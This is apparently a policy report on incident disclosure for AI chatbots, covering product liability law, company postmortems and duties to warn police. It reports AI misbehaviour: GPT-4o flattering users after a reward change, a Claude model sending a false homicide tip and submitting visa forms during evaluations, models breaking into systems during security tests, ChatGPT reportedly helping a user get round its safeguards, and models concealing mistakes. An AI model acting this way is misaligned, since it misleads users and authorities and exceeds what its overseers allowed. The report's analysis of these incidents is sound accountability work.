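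Recent court rulings address a separate question, whether injured people can sue under product liability law. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot app. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its replies. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. Neither the ruling nor the bill extends the safety agency's authority, so a company could be liable for a defect it never had to report.

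### Product safety and liability in the EU

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation has applied since 13 December 2024. A manufacturer that learns its product has caused an accident must report it "without undue delay" to the authorities of the country where it happened, through a shared online portal called the Safety Business Gateway. This duty covers accidents that cause death or serious effects on someone's health, including illness and temporary effects. The manufacturer must also report a product that it has reason to believe is dangerous, even if no accident has happened. In a recall, companies must directly notify every affected consumer they can identify.

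These duties would suit the lithium case well if they applied. They do not depend on how much computing power went into the model, so they could cover a pharmacy whose small model falls outside Article 55 of the AI Act. But the regulation defines a product as an "item", and the definition does not mention software. Its preamble refers to the mental health risks of digitally connected products, and the AI Act's preamble describes the regulation as a safety net for AI systems related to products. The regulation clearly covers a talking toy, but it is doubtful whether it covers a chatbot on a website, because a company could reasonably dispute that its software is an item.

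For compensation claims, the revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. EU countries must transpose the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A substantial update could bring an older chatbot under the new rules.

| | US section 15(b) | EU General Product Safety Regulation | EU Product Liability Directive |
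|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | report hazards within 24 hours | report accidents and dangerous products | compensate injured people |
| Chatbot in a toy | covered | covered | covered |
| Chatbot on a website | probably not covered | doubtful | covered |

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but does not have to prove negligence. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. The developer of a defective model can be liable alongside the company that built it into a chatbot. A manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a later update under its control introduced the defect.

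An old distinction between products and information would be the obstacle for the man's family. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that mistakenly advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and under the new directive's preamble, information is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that its replies are information, like the column. The family could answer that the newspaper worked as intended, whereas the update changed how the chatbot behaved with everyone who used it. The family's argument seems stronger, but the court has not confirmed it in a ruling on a chatbot.

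The directive lets a court order a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. This would help the family obtain the test results and chat logs that only the company has. But the directive does not require companies to report anything, so the family would first have to suspect the chatbot and go to court, by which time the update might have been gone for a year.

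## How AI companies have explained public failures

Most of what the public knows about chatbot failures comes from the companies themselves, because few outsiders can demand the internal records. The most useful accounts are postmortems, in which a company explains in writing what failed, why, and what it has changed. Software firms have published them after outages for years. The practice is newer for chatbots, and some companies do it much better than others.

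Microsoft explained two early chatbot failures after users had published the evidence. In March 2016 it put a chatbot called Tay on Twitter and withdrew it within a day because users had got it to post racist abuse. Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated attack. In February 2023 its Bing chatbot insulted some users and declared its love for one. Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model, and ten days after launch it limited each conversation to five questions.

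### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said publicly that day that the model had become too sycophantic. Late that night, engineers edited ChatGPT's standing instructions to reduce the effect. On Monday they began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

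By then users had been posting ChatGPT's replies for days. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects some of them. When one user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour ChatGPT was insisting they were a divine messenger. Some of these users were probably testing how far the chatbot would go, and nobody has established how many others took such replies seriously.

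OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blames the company's focus on short-term feedback and lists some planned improvements. It contains no chronology and does not say how OpenAI had tested the update. It describes the possible harm as discomfort and distress. The programmer Willison (2025), in a piece also titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's explanation "relatively thin", though he thought it notable that OpenAI had put anything about the problem on its news page.

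The second account, published on 2 May, was much better. OpenAI explained that it trains a model partly by scoring its answers with several "reward signals" and adjusting it to produce higher-scoring answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal could reward agreement. In OpenAI's early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that the behaviour raised safety concerns about mental health and risky decisions, which the first post had not mentioned.

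OpenAI's most damaging admission was that no test required for release measured sycophancy, even though its published rules for its models prohibited sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk. Suitable tests were publicly available, and Georgetown Law links to two of them. Before release, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, but their concerns were mostly about tone and style. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users rather than people with ordinary requests, such as advice about their medication.

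OpenAI had to weigh good metrics against a few testers' unease. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. Willison's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls that decision the biggest mistake and compares OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a software outage. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even without precise measurements, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

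OpenAI's account can be compared with the requirements of the EU's Code of Practice, which did not yet apply. According to the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, a signatory's report on a serious incident must include the timeline, the chain of events, the model's role, the root cause, the corrective measures, the harm caused and the people affected. OpenAI covered all of these except the harm and the people affected. It mentioned that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week but did not estimate how many had received a harmful reply.

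Neither post suggested that people who had acted on ChatGPT's advice that weekend should reconsider. Three months later, Georgetown Law was still asking how OpenAI had informed those people. OpenAI could have searched its logs for conversations about stopping medication and put a notice in those users' accounts.

Georgetown Law also asked who had approved the release, and noted that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. Its brief partly attributes the failure to departures of safety researchers and cuts in testing time before the update. The timing suggests a connection, but the brief does not show that either caused the failure, and only OpenAI's internal records could establish whether they did.

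### Grok's three failures

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs publicly on the social network X, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. California time on 14 May. The company promised to publish the instructions, stop employees from changing them without review, and have a team monitor the bot around the clock. It did not identify the person responsible or explain the motive.

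Less than eight weeks later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". On 12 July xAI apologised and explained in detail that an update to the software around the model had brought back old instructions for 16 hours. It quoted the lines it considered responsible, which told the bot to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to fear offending "politically correct" people. Publishing the exact words was an improvement on the May statement because outside researchers could test them on a model. But xAI did not explain why the review and monitoring it had promised in May had failed to prevent the second incident.

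The third failure was much worse for the people involved, and xAI explained it least. From late December 2025, users asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs, and it posted the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. In early January, X warned that users who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. On 9 January, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that it was blocking edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

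These statements covered the rules for users, but not how the feature had passed testing or how many people's photographs Grok had altered. Some news outlets quoted an apology that Grok had generated at a user's request, although a chatbot's reply to a prompt is not a statement by the company. A disclosure rule should require a named person at the company to sign its account of the incident.

### Three bugs in Claude

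Users can't easily prove a gradual decline with a screenshot. In August 2025 people complained that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, had got worse, but the complaints were inconsistent and Anthropic at first found them hard to tell apart from the usual grumbling. In a postmortem on 17 September, the company attributed the decline to three overlapping bugs in the systems that run its models:

- From 5 August, some requests went to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change on 29 August made it worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour.
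- From 25 August, a faulty server setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- A change made at about the same time exposed a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips. It sometimes made the model overlook the most likely next word.

The bugs affected different models on different hardware, which explains why only some users saw a decline. Anthropic admitted that its tests had missed what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company's privacy rules had also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to examine.

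Unlike OpenAI's account of sycophancy, Anthropic's postmortem gives measured rates. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Misrouted messages are much easier to count than bad advice, but Anthropic still did not tell individual users which of their answers might have been faulty.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

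Anthropic's October 2026 account concerns models that its own staff were testing or using, not a chatbot talking to the public. It is relevant to disclosure because people outside the company were unlikely to notice the failures. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes the best-known one. Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. The instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model filled in the tip form, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description.

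Anthropic's Claude sent a false homicide tip through a website on 18 July. The website marked it as spam, and Philadelphia police did not know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police nine days later, on 7 October. Anthropic gave the date as 8 October and said it had shared the finding as soon as its technical review was complete.

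Nine days would have been too slow under several of the rules for other products. A carmaker's deadline of five working days would have ended on 5 October, and New York's 72-hour deadline on 1 October. Anthropic could have notified the police before finishing its review, because it only needed to tell them that one tip was false. If the spam filter had let the tip through, detectives could have spent those nine days looking for a witness who did not exist.

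Anthropic says in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, that it left out the names of the organisations involved to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, and because they had asked it to. The public knows which police department received the false homicide tip because the department issued its own statement. Anthropic also did not name the government website where a model had submitted forms, which turned out to be the State Department's visa site. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports one application in May and 19 in August. Detecting the May application earlier might have prevented those in August.

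Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police objected that it was serious for an AI system to pose as a witness to a murder, whether or not anyone had acted on the tip. Both descriptions are fair, but a company that judges the severity of its own incidents also controls how soon anyone hears about them.

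Anthropic revised its explanation of some earlier failures. On 30 July, it reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during security tests. The Decoder reported that the company classed these incidents as operational errors rather than alignment failures, meaning that it blamed the test set-up more than the models' behaviour. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributed them to two alignment problems.

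Anthropic then found a fourth incident, which had happened in January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the first search, of about 141,000 test records, had missed some with internet access. Staff found these in August while assembling records for METR, the outside evaluator. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. It deserves credit for publishing the correction, but it discovered the error because it had agreed to an outside review.

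### Who noticed, how long it took, and what is missing

The table compares these cases with two earlier ones. In March 2023 a bug let some ChatGPT users see other people's conversation titles and, in some cases, their payment details. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers and refused some ordinary requests for pictures of white people.

| Case | Fault began | Who noticed | First public statement | Full account | Stated cause | People affected | Correction | Who got notice | What the company left out |
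|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT data exposure, 2023 | 20 March | users, same day | by 22 March | 24 March | bug in an open-source library | payment details of 1.2% of subscribers active in a nine-hour period | took ChatGPT offline, fixed the bug | affected subscribers | how many people's chat titles leaked |
| Gemini images, 2024 | about 1 February | users, by 21 February | 21 February | 23 February | tuning for diversity where it did not fit; too much caution | not given | paused images of people | the public | why testing missed it |
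| GPT-4o, 2025 | 24 April | users and OpenAI, by 27 April | 27 April | 2 May | several training changes combined | not given | new instructions, then rollback | the public | harm, people exposed, who approved it |
| Grok, May 2025 | 14 May | users, same day | 15 May | 15 May | unauthorised change to instructions | not given | reversed the change | the public | who did it and why |
| Grok, July 2025 | 7 July | users and xAI, 8 July | 8 July | 12 July | old instructions active again | not given | paused the bot, removed the instructions | the public | why the checks promised in May failed |
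| Claude bugs, 2025 | 5 August | users, during August | early September | 17 September | three infrastructure bugs | about 30% of Claude Code users, for one bug | fixes and rollbacks from 2 September | the public | which answers were faulty |
| Grok images, 2025–26 | late December | users and people in the photographs | early January | short statements only | not given | not given | restrictions on 9 and 14 January | the public | cause, testing, number of images |
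| False police tip, 2026 | 18 July | Anthropic, 28 September | 9 October | 9 October | instructions did not rule out forms | not given | cut internet access for internal evaluations | police, White House | name of the department |

Users noticed the fault before the company did, or at about the same time, in every case except the false tip. The table can include only failures that became public, not faults that companies found and fixed quietly, so this does not prove that companies are bad at finding faults. The pattern still supports letting public complaints start a deadline, as the crash order for automated cars does.

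Most of the delay usually comes before the company recognises the fault. OpenAI published its full account of sycophancy eight days after the release began, and xAI took about one day in May 2025 and five in July. The Claude bugs took 43 days and the false tip took 83. Companies responded quickly to outrageous replies that the public could see, and far more slowly to bugs that slightly lowered quality and to a form that nobody read. Harmful advice in a private conversation is more like the slow cases. For example, the suicides linked to chatbots and the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada followed conversations that the public could not see.

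Companies describe the technical cause of a failure more readily than its consequences. Five of the eight accounts (counting xAI's short statements in January 2026 as one) concern failures that involved members of the public but give no number for the people who received bad output. None of the eight describes what happened to a user afterwards. A company that does not know the outcomes could at least admit it and count the conversations exposed to the failure.

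The 2023 data exposure is the only case in which a company is known to have contacted affected users individually, and it is also the case that data breach laws cover most clearly. OpenAI notified the small number of subscribers whose payment details might have leaked. For the users whom ChatGPT had congratulated on stopping their medication, it published a blog post. Italy's data protection authority still fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for failing to report the breach to the authority, a decision that OpenAI contested.

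### What companies have promised to disclose

The Future of Life Institute surveyed company policies in November 2025 and found no framework at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI for reporting serious incidents. Some had promised to tell a government about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, for example, would notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than the company's second safety level requires. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had also agreed to share information with one another about national security and public safety threats. A chatbot that encourages people to stop their medication would not clearly fall under either kind of promise.

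The same companies were much more willing to publish reports on misuse by others. OpenAI regularly reported stopping propagandists and hackers from using its models, and Anthropic published similar reports. These reports are useful, but they show a company catching wrongdoers rather than explaining its own mistakes, as it would in a postmortem. When OpenAI was asked about its response to incidents, it cited the GPT-4o rollback as proof that it could withdraw a model quickly. It described the model's flattery as "our finding", which gives little credit to the users who had complained.

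On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out which examples of misbehaviour the company will disclose and what each report will contain. It was accompanied by six reports covering the previous six months. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, the framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. All six cases came from training or evaluation, and some involved models that had concealed mistakes or invented data. Anthropic has also said it wants to publish separate reports on model behaviour more often.

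These promises fill part of the gap the institute found, but mostly for failures in which a model disobeys its developer. In the GPT-4o update, by contrast, the model did what its training had rewarded, and users suffered because OpenAI had rewarded the wrong thing. The new framework may not require a report if this happened again.

### Whether voluntary accounts are enough

The best voluntary accounts are quicker and more detailed than the law would have required. OpenAI published its second account of sycophancy in about half the time California gives developers to file a short statement about a catastrophe. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic explained a compiler fault that no reporting form would have covered. Companies can also describe kinds of failure that regulators have not yet named. Before April 2025, few officials would have thought to include excessive flattery on a reporting form.

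One company's disclosure can also lead another to check its own systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that Anthropic reviewed its security tests after OpenAI disclosed that its models had got into Hugging Face. A confidential report to a regulator might not have prompted that review, or not as quickly. A disclosure duty that made companies wait for official approval before publishing would therefore do some harm.

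The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that a company can stop whenever it likes, and it has the most reason to stop when people most need an explanation. xAI explained Grok's antisemitic posts in detail in July 2025 but gave almost no explanation for the sexualised images six months later, when the harm was greater and regulators were opening investigations. xAI's legal risk was also greater by then, which probably made its lawyers more cautious.

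Outsiders also have little means of checking what companies tell them. Nobody outside OpenAI can confirm from its posts that it now blocks releases over sycophancy, and xAI's promises in May 2025 had failed by July. According to Bot Mutiny, Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosures but said they showed the need for independent verification. Anthropic found the fourth break-in while preparing records for METR, which supports his view.

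Google's silence is harder to defend than an incomplete postmortem. During a security test in May 2026, its Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies. Google said the model had stopped each time. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google disclosed the episode about four months later, and only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had published accounts of similar incidents, so Google knew what a voluntary disclosure looked like and had chosen not to make one.

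## Suicide risk and threats of violence in private chats

A warning about a suicide or a shooting is useful only before the event, whereas a postmortem can still be useful a week late. When a user tells a chatbot that they intend to kill themselves or someone else, the chatbot may be working as intended, so there may be no defect to report and no incident yet. The only sign of danger is a private message. The police, a parent or an emergency service could act on it, but they need the user's name, and a regulator that receives a form within 72 hours cannot send someone to the user that night.

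Legislators wrote the reporting rules for cars, medical devices and AI models to expose faulty products rather than dangerous users. Those rules still matter after a death, when people want to know what the company had seen and how its chatbot had replied. Drafters need to treat warnings before harm separately from explanations afterward, because the two go to different people and carry different risks.

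### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier and had not told the police.

O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether to refer it to law enforcement. They did not find "credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold, so the company closed the account and did nothing more.

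Other accounts suggest more disagreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, describes a user who wrote about gun violence over several days. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it. British Columbia goes further in its lawsuit and alleges that the review team recommended a referral and company leaders refused, though no court has tested this allegation. If the staff were divided, OpenAI made a hard judgment that turned out badly, but its position is much worse if leaders overruled the people who had read the messages.

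Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and other reports made the ban public about ten days after the attack. Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team and, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026), threatened to legislate if the company did not quickly improve its procedures. In her letter a day later, O'Leary disclosed that Van Rootselaar had opened a second account, which OpenAI had found only after the suspect's name became public. She promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

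O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for referring accounts to the police, so that a user no longer had to mention a target, a means and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have referred the June account. She wrote that work on the criteria began "several months" earlier, which probably means before the attack, but she does not say whether OpenAI rechecked accounts it had already banned. If it had, it might have referred this one in time. A rule could require companies to recheck banned accounts whenever they change their criteria.

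Sam Altman apologised to the town in April, writing, "I am deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement" (quoted in Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). British Columbia Premier David Eby called the apology "grossly insufficient". Victims and their families sued in California. In September, witnesses filed 30 more lawsuits, and Eby blamed OpenAI for them, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

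The province filed its own suit later that month. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the suit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP [Canada's federal police] could have prevented the tragedy." The claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody knows what the police would have done with a report of violent messages eight months before the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss dozens of the families' claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment, gun rules and schools.

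### The fight over the chat records

OpenAI's letter and Altman's apology dealt with the failure to call the police. They did not include ChatGPT's replies to Van Rootselaar, so it remained unclear whether the chatbot had contributed to the harm. OpenAI refused the province's request for the conversations. In the autumn, the magazine Mother Jones reported, relying partly on unnamed sources, that ChatGPT had helped her bypass its safeguards and had complimented her on weapons equipment.

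On 3 December, Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, ordered the records to be released on 8 December, except for the parts about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) sets out her reasons. OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, but no person or body there had asserted a privacy interest, and the province opposed secrecy. OpenAI also failed to show that the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. The judge said a central issue in the cases was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems.

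The replies therefore became public only after almost ten months and a court order. A confidential report to a regulator could have let someone outside OpenAI examine them in February without publishing a teenager's conversations. The police investigation would not have justified refusing such a report, since the RCMP never asked the court to seal the records.

### What OpenAI knew about Adam Raine

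Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents found his ChatGPT conversations afterwards. In a complaint filed that August, they allege that the chatbot encouraged him and helped him plan his death. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the company never stopped a conversation. OpenAI denies responsibility. In its reply to the court, it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had broken its terms of use. The court has not ruled on the case.

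Both sets of numbers could be accurate. If they are, OpenAI's software repeatedly measured the danger, but only the chatbot responded to it, and his parents did not know about it.

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI disclosed in a post, *Helping people when they need it most*, that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, and that the company had learned this "over time". A rule like the one for carmakers would have required OpenAI to report this known defect, which could endanger users, without waiting for a death or a lawsuit.

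The post also disclosed that conversations suggesting an intention to hurt others went to human reviewers and possibly to the police, as heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* highlighted. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* explains that OpenAI responded to signs of self-harm by offering help, but did not refer these users to the police, to protect their privacy. A week later, OpenAI previewed stronger protections for teenagers and a way for users to add trusted contacts, as Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported.

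State attorneys general have since sued OpenAI too, Florida's in June 2026 and those of eight other states in October (*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Tech Policy Press, October 2026). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections". These are also allegations, but they give the company's internal flags new importance, because a state that can show what OpenAI had measured can compare it with what the company was telling parents.

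### Why companies cannot report every case

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people a week

Another 0.07%, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, although some people are in both groups. OpenAI warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change materially. If the 0.15% rate still holds for today's 1.2 billion users, it amounts to 1.8 million people a week.

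The FDA received about 25,000 reports a week from all medical device manufacturers in the period that Everhart and colleagues studied. Reporting every ChatGPT user with signs of suicidal planning would produce nearly fifty times as many from one product. At five minutes per report, reviewing them would take 2,500 people working full time. Most of the reports would describe no failure, because the chatbot may have answered well. They would also put many users' most private writing into a government file.

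A regulator would learn more from the number of bad replies, which OpenAI did not provide. It estimated that its latest model gave 65% fewer unsatisfactory replies about self-harm and suicide, but that could be a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. On a set of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations, the share of satisfactory replies rose from 77% to 91%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million would not give the number of people harmed. Clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so any count of bad replies will depend partly on who rates them.

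### False alarms about violence

Planned attacks are much rarer than suicidal thoughts, and rarity makes accurate detection extremely difficult. Suppose that one in a million of 800 million weekly users is planning a serious attack, which is 800 people. Software flags 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If *p* is the share of users planning an attack, *s* the share of those users whom the software flags, and *f* the share of other users whom it flags by mistake, then:

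share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

With these numbers, about 0.09% of the people the software flags are real planners. It finds 720 of the 800 planners but also flags about 800,000 other people, including novelists, frightened witnesses and teenagers making bad jokes. Suppose human reviewers then refer 90% of the real planners they see to the police, and 1% of the others. A stricter software setting might wrongly flag only 0.001% of harmless users but catch only half of the planners.

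| Each week | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Planners flagged, out of 800 | 720 | 400 |
| Other users flagged | about 800,000 | about 8,000 |
| Planners referred to the police | 648 | 360 |
| Other users referred to the police | about 8,000 | about 80 |
| Share of referrals that are correct | 7.5% | 82% |
| Planners missed | 152 | 440 |

The sensitive setting would send the police to the wrong person more than 400,000 times a year, and the strict setting would miss more than half of the attackers. These rates are all invented, and the strict column is probably too optimistic, because the harmless messages that a strict filter flags are the ones that most resemble real threats, so reviewers would find them harder to dismiss. If only one user in ten million were planning an attack, fewer than 1% of referrals under the sensitive setting would be correct.

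OpenAI acknowledges the same problem in a footnote about its mental health estimates, comparing detection to testing for a rare disease. It accepts some false positives to find enough of the real cases. That is reasonable when a flagged chat is counted in a statistic or answered with a helpline number, but much less reasonable when it leads to a police visit.

### California's chatbot laws

California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have and publish a protocol for suicide and self-harm that includes referring users to crisis services. A companion chatbot is one that gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. A general assistant can qualify, but a pharmacy's customer service bot normally would not. From July 2027, operators must also tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many crisis referrals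 they made and what their protocols are, without identifying anyone. The office will publish the data.

This is one of the few laws anywhere that require chatbot companies to report on harm of this kind, which the state laws on frontier models leave out. Requiring a count of referrals avoids a large number of individual case reports, but the count is a poor measure of safety. A chatbot that shows a helpline number and then keeps encouraging the user adds one to the count, as does a chatbot that handles the conversation well.

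From 1 July 2027, SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, will require an operator to complete a child-safety risk assessment before it launches or substantially modifies a companion chatbot in California (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). The assessment must cover psychological, emotional and other harms, and what the operator did about the risks it found. Brinsa expects that even making a chatbot warmer could require a new assessment. If a parent sues after a death, the assessment would be evidence of what the company had foreseen, which is usually the hardest kind to get.

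The law also requires memory and notifications to be off by default for children and limits children to two hours of chatting a day. These protections could prevent some harm, but they do not alert parents when their child is in danger.

### Canada's Bill C-34

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June 2026. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to hurt themselves or someone else, a regulated chatbot service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) notes that the service must connect the user to a human available at that moment. That could be demanding. If ten million people in Canada used ChatGPT each week and OpenAI's 0.15% figure applied to them, crisis services would need to be ready for up to 15,000 people a week.

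The bill is more cautious about notifying the police. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, a new Digital Safety Commission would issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP about content that may signal a threat to someone's life. DLA Piper notes that the bill's transparency rules require companies to publish safety plans and statistics but do not require them to report incidents. A company that made the same decision as OpenAI did in June 2025 might therefore ignore a guideline without breaking a reporting law. It could still face penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, for breaking other parts of the act.

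CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that restricting young people's access does not settle what a company must do when its systems detect alarming behaviour by a user of any age. A firm duty would be harder to defend in court than guidelines. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) already lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages, and a law that made companies pass private conversations to the police would engage that right more directly.

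The bill is not yet law. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that a House of Commons committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so some version will probably pass. The guidelines will take longer. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition MP who cited government estimates that the commission would need 12 to 18 months or more to start work. If the bill passed in spring 2027, companies might have no official guidance on calling the police until 2028.

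### What therapists must do

Psychotherapists have faced the same decision for fifty years. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later.

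In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps. California later limited therapists' liability to cases where a patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Other states' rules vary, and some permit a warning without requiring one. In 1978 a California appeal court declined to extend the duty to warn to cases where a patient is a danger only to herself.

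A similar duty for chatbot companies would cover far fewer conversations than a duty to report every alarming message, because it would require a serious threat and usually an identifiable victim. It might not have covered Tumbler Ridge, since Van Rootselaar's messages in June 2025 may not have named anyone. A therapist has a few dozen patients, can ask them questions, and will probably see them again next week, whereas OpenAI has more than a billion users and often does not know who they are. However, OpenAI has a word-for-word record of conversations and software that can search it.

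### When a warning is worth the cost

OpenAI now varies its response with the kind of danger. The table shows the policy from *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) and the likely consequences of a mistake.

| Sign of danger | Who hears about it | If the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| An adult in distress | the user, who sees crisis resources; a chosen contact, under a feature OpenAI said was coming soon | an unnecessary message, or an awkward call from a friend |
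| A teenager in acute distress | parents, if they have linked accounts and reviewers see possible signs | a family argument, or worse if the parents are abusive |
| An imminent and credible risk to others | the police | officers question, search or injure someone harmless |

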